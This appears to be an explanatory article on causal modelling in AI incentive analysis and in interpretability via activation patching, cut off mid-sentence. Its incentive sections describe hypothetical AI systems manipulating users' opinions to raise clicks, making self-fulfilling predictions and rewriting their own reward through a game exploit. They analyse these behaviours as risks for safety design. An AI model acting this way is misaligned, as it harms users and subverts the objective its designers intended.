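# Causal modelling in incentive analysis and in interpretability: how far the skill transfers

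## Causal models and the two kinds of research that use them

A causal model is a mathematical description of how some variables determine others, which lets one work out what would happen if someone intervened to change one of them. Epidemiologists and economists use causal models to estimate the effects of drugs and policies. Two kinds of AI safety research use them too. In incentive analysis, researchers draw a causal diagram of an AI agent and its surroundings and use it to work out what the agent has reason to control or respond to. In causal interpretability, researchers change the numbers inside a trained neural network while it runs, and infer from the change in its output what the altered part does. The two fields share most of their definitions and notation, but the daily work is quite different, so someone moving from one to the other needs to know which habits to keep.

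### Equations and interventions

Incentive analysis and interpretability both use structural causal models, in the form Judea Pearl gave them in *Causality* (2000). Each variable in such a model has one equation, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and, where needed, a random input from outside the model. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces a causal graph. In incentive analysis, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) requires this graph to have no loops. In interpretability, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) allows loops, though most of its examples have none.

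Three variables are enough to show most of the ideas. Let D be 0 or 1, and let

M = D

Y = -D + M + 3DM

D affects Y both directly and through M, so M is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. The term 3DM is an interaction, which is nonzero only when D and M are both 1. It is included because without it, several substantively different definitions would give the same number.

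| D | M | Y | How the row comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | D = 0, no intervention |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | D = 0, with M set to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | -1 | D = 1, with M set to 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | D = 1, no intervention |

Without an intervention, M always equals D, so the system produces only the first and last rows. The middle two require an intervention. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, do(M = 0) replaces "M = D" with "M = 0" and keeps the equation for Y. This removes the arrow from D to M. D does not change, because an intervention affects only what is downstream of it. A researcher can also replace an equation with a different equation instead of a constant, such as M = 1 - D, and both papers call this a soft intervention.

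### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes them as seeing, doing and imagining.

The level of association concerns how seeing one variable should change one's expectations about another. Somebody who watches the D-M-Y system without intervening sees only Y = 0 and Y = 3, and the rules Y = 3D and Y = 3M both fit everything they see, however long they watch. A single intervention, do(M = 0) while D is 1, rules out both, because Y is then -1.

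*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of this with trained agents. The agents walked through a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end, and the floor (grass or sand) matched the pill's location perfectly. Agent A had trained only on mazes with that match, while agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill. The two were almost indistinguishable by observation, since each went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The experimenters then placed the pill independently of the floor. With the pill set to the left, B still went left with probability 0.996, but A did so with probability 0.536, close to chance, because it had been following the floor.

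A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if something had been different, given what actually happened. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, contrasts "if I take aspirin, will my headache go?" (intervention) with "was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" (counterfactual). Two models can agree on the first question and disagree on the second. Suppose that in one model, half of all people recover within the hour whatever they take. In another, which is unrealistic but valid, half recover only if they take aspirin and the other half only if they do not. A randomised trial cannot distinguish these models, because half of each group recovers in both. But if a woman took aspirin and recovered, the first model implies that she would have recovered anyway, and the second that she would still have the headache without it. To compute either answer, one infers from what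 happened which kind of person she is, replaces the equation for aspirin so that she takes none, and recomputes her outcome.

That calculation needs the equations themselves. In a short note, *3 layer causal hierarchy*, Pearl says the whole top level requires them, whereas randomised trials can settle questions about interventions. Shpitser and Pearl (2008) give the general rule in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* that each level needs more detailed information than the one below.

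The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the boundary between the upper two levels, objecting that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023), a paper in logic, takes up his objection and redraws the boundary so that second-level questions use only the conditional "if X were set to x", while third-level questions combine that conditional with conditioning on something observed. This makes the second level narrower than Pearl's. The boundary matters less for a model without random inputs, such as D-M-Y. Once D is known, there are no hidden circumstances left to infer, so "what would Y have been?" and "what will Y be if I set this?" have the same answer.

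### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of a cause on an outcome is how much the outcome changes when somebody changes the cause and lets the variables downstream change in response. Changing D from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 3, so the total effect of D on Y is 3.

The other two effects use the notation Y(a, M(b)), which means the value Y would take if D were a and M had the value it would have had under D = b. This is a nested counterfactual, the value an outcome would take if one variable had the value it would have had under a different choice or input.

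The direct effect is the part of the change that remains when the mediator stays at its reference value, here the value it has under D = 0:

Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0)) = -1 - 0 = -1

The effect depends on the reference value. With M held at 1 throughout, the same move in D changes Y by 3 - 1 = 2. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013, first published in 2001) describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if a doctor treats him with a certain drug, which works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if his aspirin is held at zero, its untreated level, but it does have one if his aspirin is held at some positive dose. Pearl calls the first quantity the natural direct effect, which is the one defined above, and the second the controlled direct effect.

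Indirect effects gave theorists more trouble. One can block the route through M by holding M still, but there is no variable to hold still that would block the direct arrow from D to Y. Pearl got round this by holding the cause and switching the mediator. Withhold the drug, and give the patient as much aspirin as he would have taken had he been on it. The indirect effect, then, is the change in the outcome when only the mediator switches to the value it would have under the other setting of the cause:

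Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0)) = 1 - 0 = 1

In a linear model the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Here they do not: -1 and 1 make 0, and the total effect is 3. The interaction term is what is missing, since it needs D and M to be 1 together and neither calculation puts them there. If one holds D at 1 instead of 0 while switching M, the indirect effect becomes

Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0)) = 3 - (-1) = 4

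and now -1 + 4 = 3, as one would like. Both conventions are in use. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) holds the cause at 1 and mentions the other option. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, holds it at 0, and complains that an indirect effect defined as whatever makes the sum come out is redundant and no longer describes the same direction of change as the other two effects. He does give the larger number a meaning of its own. In his terms, 4 measures how much of the response is owed to mediation, and 1 measures how much mediation explains by itself. Anyone who reports an indirect effect for a system with interactions should therefore state where they held the cause.

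In medicine, Y(1, M(0)) is hard to measure. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) classes it as "cross-world" because it combines a patient's outcome under treatment with the same patient's mediator without treatment, and nobody can observe both. In general, it cannot be determined even from an experiment that randomises both treatment and mediator. According to Pearl, researchers stopped pursuing natural effects for nine years after James Robins and Sander Greenland pointed this out in 1992.

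Neither of the two AI fields has this problem in its usual form. A researcher with a network can run it on one input, store a value, and insert that value while running it on another. In *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of language models, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call this situation almost the opposite of most real-world causal analysis, because the investigator knows the causal model completely, can intervene at will and can read every variable at once. In incentive analysis, the modeller has written the diagram and, if there are also equations, can compute the effect of an intervention by substitution. In the standard setting, as Bareinboim (2025) describes it, the true model is hidden and the task is to decide whether a causal quantity can be computed from assumptions and data. Much of a statistics course in causal inference is about that task, so someone who comes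 to either AI field from such a course will probably use less of it than they expect.

### One set of equations, two readings

In the first reading, an agent chooses D, M is something in the world, and Y is the agent's utility, the quantity it maximises. One of Everitt and colleagues' running examples has this structure: a system picks posts to show a user, the posts influence the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together determine how often the user clicks. Suppose D = 1 means polarising posts and M = 1 means that the user's opinions have shifted. In the toy model, whose numbers are not from Everitt and colleagues, the agent does best with D = 1, which yields 3, while D = 0 yields 0. If the user's opinions did not shift, D = 1 would yield -1 and D = 0 would be the better choice. The polarising posts therefore benefit the agent only because they shift the user's opinions. Everitt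 and colleagues give formal criteria for identifying such incentives from a diagram.

On this reading, D has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, the rule by which it turns what it observes into a decision. The diagram marks which nodes are decisions, which are utilities and which are neither, and is called a causal influence diagram. The marking comes from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard and others developed influence diagrams to help people decide well. Everitt and colleagues took the causal part from Pearl and used the diagrams to predict what a system trained to optimise some objective will do. They ask whether an agent following an optimal policy will depend on a sensitive attribute such as race, or try to influence something its designers would rather it left alone. Writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues justify this approach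 more broadly by arguing that people want AI agents that influence the world well and respond properly to instructions, and that influence and response are both causal concepts.

In the second reading, D is an input to a neural network, M is a component of the network, and Y is the network's output. The network is usually a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position. The vectors pass through a series of layers, and each layer adds two outputs to the vector at each position. One comes from an attention step, which brings in information from that position and earlier ones. The other comes from a small network that processes each position separately. The attention step consists of several attention heads side by side, each with learned weights that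 determine which positions it draws on and what it takes from them. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. An activation is the value any of these parts takes on a particular input, such as the vector that one head in the tenth layer produces at the last word of a sentence.

McGrath and colleagues treat the network as a structural causal model in which the input text is the outside input, the activations and logits are the variables, and the network's computations are the equations. In D-M-Y terms, D = 1 might be a prompt that produces the behaviour under study and D = 0 a matched prompt that does not, with M the activation of one head and Y the logit of the answer. To get the row with D = 1 and M = 0, a researcher uses activation patching, which means running the first prompt, overwriting the head's activation with its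 value from the second, and letting the later layers compute as usual.

Every part of such a model is visible, but very little of it is intelligible. Geiger and colleagues remark that researchers already know, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network. To determine when a simple algorithm that a person can follow is a faithful interpretation of the network's opaque one, they use causal abstraction, a relation in which a simple causal model predicts what interventions on a more detailed one will do. They built it on work by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues and by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, using the same notion of intervention that Everitt and colleagues took from Pearl. Two of Geiger's co-authors, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard, also co-wrote the chapter on Pearl's hierarchy.

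An incentive analyst assumes the equations that describe the world and works out the equation for D, whereas an interpretability researcher already has every equation and works out what M means.

### The parts of the skill

"Causal modelling" is too coarse a name for a skill if the question is whether it carries over. The workflow in Déletang and colleagues gives an idea of what it contains. Their analyst probes an agent in test environments, picks variables, writes down a structural causal model, estimates the unknown probabilities from simulated runs, puts questions to the model, and checks the answers against the simulator. Five sub-skills cover this and the corresponding work on networks:

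1. Choosing the variables. Somebody has to settle that "the user's opinion" is one variable, or that the unit of study is a single head and not a whole layer. Déletang and colleagues add a caution, citing Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock: for arbitrary interventions to make sense, the variables should be logically independent of one another.

2. Drawing the graph. In D-M-Y this means three arrows. In a drawn diagram each missing arrow is an assumption about the world, and it may be wrong; in a network the architecture dictates which arrows are possible.

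3. Specifying an intervention. "Switch M off" does not yet specify one. The researcher must state which equation goes, what replaces it (zero, an average, the value from another input) and what the other variables are doing meanwhile.

4. Computing an effect. Here that means getting 3, -1, and 1 or 4 from the table, and knowing which of the last two one has computed.

5. Judging the evidence. In the maze, agent A's 0.996 was good evidence that it could solve the mazes it had trained on, and poor evidence that it was going for the pill.

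## Finding an agent's incentives in a causal diagram

The designer of a recommender system rarely knows the equations that link the posts it shows to its users' opinions, but usually knows what the system will observe, what it can choose and what it is rewarded for. Everitt and colleagues built their method for this situation. It uses only the arrows of a causal influence diagram to show which incentives an optimal agent might have and which it cannot have.

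Such diagrams now have many uses. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists work that uses them to study reward tampering, where a system changes its own reward function, and to formally define honesty, deception and manipulation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies them to the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

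### From a decision problem to a diagram

In one of the two examples in Everitt and colleagues' paper, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions that do not treat people differently because of their race or gender.

The analyst starts by naming the decision, the observations and the utility. Here the decision is the predicted grade, the model observes the applicant's gender and high school, and the utility is the accuracy of the prediction.

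Next come the causal links. Everitt and colleagues assume that race affects which high school a student attends, that the school affects the quality of their education, and that their education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these. The diagram then consists of these arrows:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

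The predicted grade is a decision node, accuracy is a utility node, and the rest are chance nodes. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before it decides, so its policy may depend on it. The other arrows represent causal influence. The diagram has no loops, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

The analyst then removes observations that cannot help because they add no information about the utility beyond what the decision and the other observations already supply. The analyst tests for this with d-separation, checking whether every path between the observation and the utility is blocked, whichever way the arrows point. A variable in the middle of a path normally blocks it if the variable's value is known. But if the arrows on both sides point into the variable, it blocks the path unless its value, or that of something downstream of it, is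 known. In Pearl's standard example, either a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm. The two causes are unrelated until someone hears the alarm, after which news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

The high school passes this test because the path through education and grade to accuracy is open. Gender fails because every path from it to accuracy is blocked. Its only arrow goes to the predicted grade. A path that continues directly to accuracy is blocked by the predicted grade, and a path that goes back through the high school is blocked because the high school is already an input to the model. The analyst therefore deletes the arrow from gender to the predicted grade. Other observations fail the test because they are redundant. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a system that recommends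 a calorie intake and observes both a step count and an estimate of walking distance. The estimate adds no information if it is calculated from the step count alone.

The agent can do just as well without these arrows. Suppose an optimal policy uses gender, and we feed it the same gender for every applicant. Once the school is known, gender carries no information about the grade, so the expected accuracy stays the same. The altered policy is therefore still optimal, and it ignores the applicant's gender. Everitt and colleagues prove that such arrows can be deleted without lowering the agent's best expected performance in every diagram with a single decision. The diagram that remains is called the minimal reduction of the original.

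### The four incentives

Value of information and value of control come from decision analysis and describe what an agent could gain from more knowledge or power than it has. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain why these concepts are a poor guide to behaviour. A chess program would always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it had no way to do so. They therefore define two further incentives, which concern what an agent does with the observations and influence it has. All four concepts appear in the 2021 paper.

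A variable has value of information if observing it raises the maximum expected utility the agent can achieve. We can test for this by adding an arrow from the variable to the decision and applying the d-separation test above. The concept applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision, because an arrow from a downstream variable would create a loop.

A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on the variable would change the decision in at least one situation. The criterion is that the minimal reduction contains a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from the variable to the decision.

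A variable has value of control if the agent could get higher expected utility by choosing that variable's equation as well as its own policy. The criterion, again applied to the minimal reduction, is a directed path from the variable to a utility node.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing only that variable to the value it would have had under some other decision would change expected utility. This change in utility is an indirect effect in Pearl's sense. The criterion is a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through the variable.

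For the grade predictor, the criteria give these results:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | possible | possible | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| High school | possible | possible | possible | no |
| Education | possible | no | possible | no |
| Grade | possible | no | possible | no |
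| Accuracy | does not apply | does not apply | possible | possible |

A model with access to an applicant's high school would predict no better if it also had access to their race, but race influences which school the applicant attends, and through it the prediction. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute is present exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute would change the decision. They suggest withholding the high school from the model. This removes the response incentive on race but gives race value of information, because the model can no longer get from the school what race would reveal. If the model later gained access to race through an unexpected correlation, it could use race to improve its predictions.

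The value-of-control column is correct even though no university can change an applicant's race or past schooling, because grades would be easier to predict if everyone had attended the same school. The model has no instrumental control incentive on any of these variables, because its prediction affects only its own accuracy.

The content recommender, the paper's other example, does have a worrying control incentive. Besides posts, opinions and clicks, its full diagram includes the user's original opinions, which help determine their later ones, and the system's model of those original opinions. Every variable except the decision could have value of control, but only the later opinions and the clicks lie on a path from the posts to the utility. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent makes its decision twice. One copy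 of the decision affects the world only through the user's opinions, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the clicks, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks, using a separately trained model of what the user would originally have clicked on. The user's later opinions then no longer affect the reward. This works only if the click predictor does not itself include the effects of changed opinions, so Carey and colleagues suggest training it on data from users who each saw a single post. They also warn that removing the incentive on one variable achieves little if an incentive on a proxy for it produces the same decisions. Even without a control incentive, the posts may still change people's opinions as a side effect, which the definition of a control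 incentive deliberately excludes.

### Possible is weaker than present

All four criteria are exact. A diagram admits an incentive, marked "possible" in the table, if at least one set of equations and probabilities that fits the diagram produces it, even if others don't. A "no" means that no such set produces the incentive.

The proof that a path from the decision through X to the utility is enough for a control incentive on X does not depend on how the real recommender behaves. Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are 0. The agent's only optimal decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility would be 0, so there is a control incentive on X. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the same kind of construction for a definition of intention,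 which differs from a control incentive but has the same graphical criteria.

The D-M-Y system shows that a diagram can admit positive value of control on a variable even when the actual value is 0. Its diagram has an arrow from M to Y, so it admits positive value of control on M. But with M = D, the agent already reaches Y = 3, the highest value Y can take, so being able to set M as well would gain it nothing. If M = 1 - D instead, the diagram is the same, but the best the agent can do is D = 0, which gives M = 1 and Y = 1. With control over M it could still reach Y = 3, so the value of control on M is 2.

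In the original system, there is an instrumental control incentive on M because Y falls from 3 to -1 if D stays at 1 while M takes the value it would have under D = 0. The value of control on M is nevertheless 0. Everitt and colleagues describe the control incentive as a refinement of value of control, in the sense that any diagram that admits a control incentive on a variable also admits value of control on it. An individual model can still have the incentive without the value, because value of control measures what extra control would add, and an agent that already controls M perfectly would gain nothing from more.

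Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram can overestimate incentives, since a possible incentive is not always a real one. They cite a 1995 result by Christopher Meek, that almost all choices of probabilities make two variables dependent if the diagram allows it, and suggest that something similar probably holds for incentives. This seems about right for value of control in D-M-Y. Control over M is worth zero here only because M copies D exactly. If M matched D only 90 per cent of the time, D = 1 would yield 2.6 on average, and control over M would be worth 0.4.

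If one option is much better than the other whatever the weather, a forecast is worthless to the person choosing, and small changes to the numbers will not alter that. It therefore seems too optimistic to assume that the value of information is zero only by rare coincidence. The analyst needs at least rough numbers to claim that an incentive is present, and also to say how strong it is, since the diagram cannot show strength at all.

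### How the analysis goes wrong

A diagram can fit all the data but still get an agent's incentives wrong because its causal structure is wrong. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams of the same situation, one with an arrow from X to the utility and one without. Both diagrams give the same joint distribution of the variables, whatever policy the agent follows. If X does affect the utility, only the diagram with the arrow correctly shows that X has value of control and an instrumental control incentive.

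In the D-M-Y example, the rules Y = 3M and Y = 3D both fit everything an observer sees, but they imply different incentives. Under Y = 3M, the arrows run from D to M to Y, and switching M to its value under D = 0 lowers Y from 3 to 0, so the agent has a control incentive on M. Under Y = 3D, there is no arrow from M to Y, so the agent has no such incentive. If M is the user's opinion, whether the recommender benefits from changing it depends on which rule is true. Nobody could settle that by watching posts, opinions and clicks, even under many different policies. Somebody would have to change opinions by other means and see whether the clicks changed.

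The appendix has a second pair of diagrams, which differ in the direction of the arrow between two variables. The distributions again match under every policy, but only the diagram with the true direction shows that the variable at the start of the arrow can have a response incentive or value of control. All four diagrams satisfy an older, weaker standard of causality, due to David Heckerman and Ross Shachter, which requires only that everything the decision affects lie downstream of it. Incentive analysis needs every arrow to be causal, including those upstream of the decision. Value of information is the exception, because it depends on what can be inferred about one variable from another, not on what causes what.

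A missing arrow can be just as misleading, and it is easier to overlook. For example, a system might answer questions about future stock prices and earn reward for being right. People may trade on its answers, and if the system is respected, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt could help cause the bankruptcy. A designer who thinks of the system as a passive forecaster will leave out the arrow from its answer to the world. When that arrow is included, the diagram has a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the system may have an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

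Everitt, Ortega and colleagues use this example to explain a proposal by Stuart Armstrong. A coin toss decides whether people read the system's answer. If they read it, the reward is always 0, and if nobody reads it, the system is rewarded for accuracy. In both cases the path is incomplete, because either the link to the reward or the link to the world is missing.

Designers know many of the arrows because they chose the system's inputs and objective. The arrows they leave out tend to be ones they never thought of. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make it run arbitrary code, which in principle would let an agent rewrite its own reward. Control incentives depend only on directed paths, so an unnecessary arrow can make the analysis report an incentive that doesn't exist, but it can't make the analysis miss a real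 one. For this reason it makes sense to include doubtful arrows, or to repeat the analysis with several plausible diagrams.

The analysis can also fail when the diagram is right but the agent is not optimal. In the maze experiment, once the experimenters had placed the pill independently of the floor, every optimal policy would respond to the pill, but agent A still followed the floor. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defend it as the limit that increasingly intelligent agents approach. That makes the assumption reasonable for predicting what stronger systems will tend towards, but a poor basis for claims about a particular trained model.

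*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which is about incentives built into personal AI agents, makes the related point that an incentive has no effect on an agent's behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem, however people describe the incentive.

A system can still use a variable that it has no incentive to respond to. If gender has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy ignores it, but another might use it to break ties, and a badly trained predictor might use it for no good reason. The criteria also assume a single decision, with any other agents' policies held fixed, so they can fail when other agents re-optimise their policies after a change.

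### What is familiar to an interpretability researcher, and what is new

In the D-M-Y system, the value Y = -1 establishes a control incentive on M. Activation patching would produce the same value in a network, so readers who know that method do not need to relearn interventions and nested counterfactuals.

Decision nodes are new. They have no equation until the agent adopts a policy. The analyst does not see that policy, and so has to reason about all the policies that would maximise the utility. This requires a utility node, which has no counterpart in an ordinary patching experiment. The logit that a researcher measures there is an outcome that interests the researcher, but the network need not maximise it.

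*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes between auditing a fixed model and auditing a training procedure. An auditor checks a model for unfairness by computing a chosen measure of fairness for it, and checks a training procedure by asking whether every optimal predictor would violate that measure. Interpretability researchers are used to auditing a fixed model, which need not be optimal for anything.

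Researchers who work on neural networks probably need the most practice at proving results from the graph alone. Incentive analysis relies mostly on missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct influence whatever the equations are. The graph of a transformer rules out much less, because nearly every component can affect the output through the layers above it, and a test for directed paths would find a possible effect almost everywhere. These researchers therefore learn to measure effects and pay little attention to d-separation. For incentive analysis, they have to learn the rules of d-separation and get used to negative results that require no measurement and hold for every set of equations that fits the diagram.

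## Measuring what a network component does by activation patching

Researchers usually use activation patching, which swaps activations between runs on two inputs, to find out which of a transformer's components matter for a particular behaviour. In *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger places it in the tradition of mediation analysis that began with Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001, and that Jesse Vig and colleagues applied to language models in 2020.

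### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris", and the matched prompt "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome". The run on the first prompt is the clean run, because it produces the behaviour under study. The run on the second is the corrupted run. With this pair, the experiment goes as follows:

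1. Choose the behaviour and the inputs. The behaviour here is naming the city a landmark stands in. The prompts ask the same question in the same words, and they should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.
2. Choose an output measure, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".
3. Run the network on both prompts, recording the measure each time and storing the activations from the clean run.
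4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with its stored clean value. The later layers compute as usual.
5. Compare the patched run with the corrupted run.
6. Repeat this for every component of interest, and for many pairs of prompts.

To make scores comparable between prompts, researchers usually divide by the gap between the two original runs:

score = (patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted)

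A score of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean result completely.

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) show one such patch on a large open-weight model. They copied the vector at the word "Tower" in layer 20 into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Patching that one vector was therefore enough to change which landmark the model was answering about.

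Step 6 uses most of the compute. As *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out, the number of runs grows with the number of inputs times the number of components. For large models, researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates the effects from gradients.

### Choosing the inputs

Activation patching can only reveal components that process the difference between the two prompts, so it misses any component that does the same thing for both, however important it is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with prompts about the Colosseum. Pairing the English prompt with its Italian translation locates where the model stores the language. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. Pairing "in the city of" with "in the country of"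 can locate what determines which fact the model retrieves.

The choice of corrupted prompt can change which components patching finds. In one well-studied task, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced this behaviour to a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Three of these heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. Patching found only one of the three when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary". Nearly every variant of the method found all three when they changed the first two names instead.

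Some researchers skip the second prompt and add random noise to the vectors of the key words. This is convenient, but it can push the network into a state it never reaches on real text. On clean prompts, the name movers give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When the names are swapped, the pattern is the same with the roles reversed. With noise, the two names receive 0.26 and 0.21. In experiments on factual recall in a larger GPT-2 model, noise also produced peaks two to five times as high as word replacement did. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words wherever possible, though they do not claim that the noise results are illusory.

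Good pairs take work to build. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when a comment or function name contradicts the code. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python snippets: one in which code and description agree, one with a changed description (such as "odd" for "even"), and one with changed code. Each change had to take the same number of tokens in all four models they tested. Sometimes the data already contains pairs. For reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, *reward-lens* (2026) uses the preferred and the rejected answer from the preference data.

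### Choosing the measure and the replacement value

Measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the right answer can miss components that work against that answer. GPT-2 small has heads that do this, and a patch that restores one of them should lower the score. But in Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the probability of the original answer was already down to 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. One such head scored -0.022, just short of the detection threshold of about -0.027. They detected it when they used the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

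Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference. Each component adds its output to a running sum, so its contribution to the logits is roughly additive, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference also cancels out anything that raises the logits of all names equally. However, a patch that merely damages the corrupted run will make "Rome" less likely, and so look as if it had restored "Paris". Researchers should therefore also check the two logits separately. Computing several measures takes almost no extra computation once the runs exist.

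Instead of taking the replacement value from another prompt, researchers can set an activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. In the D-M-Y system with D = 1, setting M to 0 lowers Y from 3 to -1, a measured effect of 4. If M is 0 as often as it is 1, its average is 0.5, and setting M to 0.5 lowers Y from 3 to 1, a measured effect of 2. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that the choice of replacement value can change which circuit (the set of components credited with a behaviour) a researcher finds in the same model on the same task.

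A value from a matched prompt is usually the best choice because it removes only the difference between the prompts and is a value the network produces. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and an average may be a value that never occurs, like the 0.5 here. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that a clean activation may be incompatible with the corrupted context.

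### Two directions, two scores

The patches so far have put clean activations into the corrupted run, which is called denoising. Noising does the reverse, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see what stops working.

D-M-Y can be treated as a very small network with output Y = -D + M + 3DM. In the clean run, D = 1, M = 1 and Y = 3. In the corrupted run, D, M and Y are all 0.

- Denoising keeps D at 0 and sets M to its clean value of 1. Then Y = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so the patch raises Y from 0 to 1.
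- Noising keeps D at 1 and sets M to its corrupted value of 0. Then Y = -1 + 0 + 0 = -1, so the patch lowers Y from 3 to -1.

M therefore scores 1 in one direction and 4 in the other. These are the indirect effects computed earlier, with the cause held at 0 and at 1. They differ because M affects the interaction term only when D is 1.

Dividing the scores by 3, the gap between the runs, gives 1/3 and 4/3. The second is above 1 because removing M leaves nothing to offset the -D term, and so does more than undo the clean result. A reader told only that M accounts for a third of the behaviour, or only that it accounts for more than all of it, would get a poor idea of what M does.

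Heimersheim and Nanda explain the asymmetry with logic gates. Suppose that C is on only if A and B are both on. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't turn C on, because B is still off, but corrupting either one in the clean run turns C off. Noising therefore finds both components, while denoising finds neither. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds both, because restoring either turns C on, and noising finds neither, because the component left intact keeps C on.

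For this reason, they describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. A component that is sufficient in this sense may still depend on others. In their made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early attention head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, but the head still matters because the neuron's clean value already includes the information the head copied.

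Published scores do not all use the same direction, so anyone comparing two papers has to check the direction first. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the score by noising, as patched minus clean, which would give M a score of -4. They note that several widely used tools for finding circuits measure restoration instead.

### Effects that any disturbance would produce

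In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and cites work in which circuit discovery and other causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

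The paper proposes a test. Run the whole analysis on the trained network, then on B copies of it with random weights, and count how many copies score at least as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

The paper's experiments apply the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations. Probes at every layer of BERT, an early Google language model, did much better than chance at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. The words themselves carry much of the information, and random layers preserve it. By contrast, the last layers of a small model called Pythia encoded the locations of places significantly better than the same layers with random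 weights, although the word vectors alone already held much of that information.

For patching, random networks are an awkward control. A network with random weights does not answer "Paris", so the gap between its clean and corrupted runs may be close to zero, and the score divides by that gap. Several 2026 studies instead keep the trained network and put something meaningless into it:

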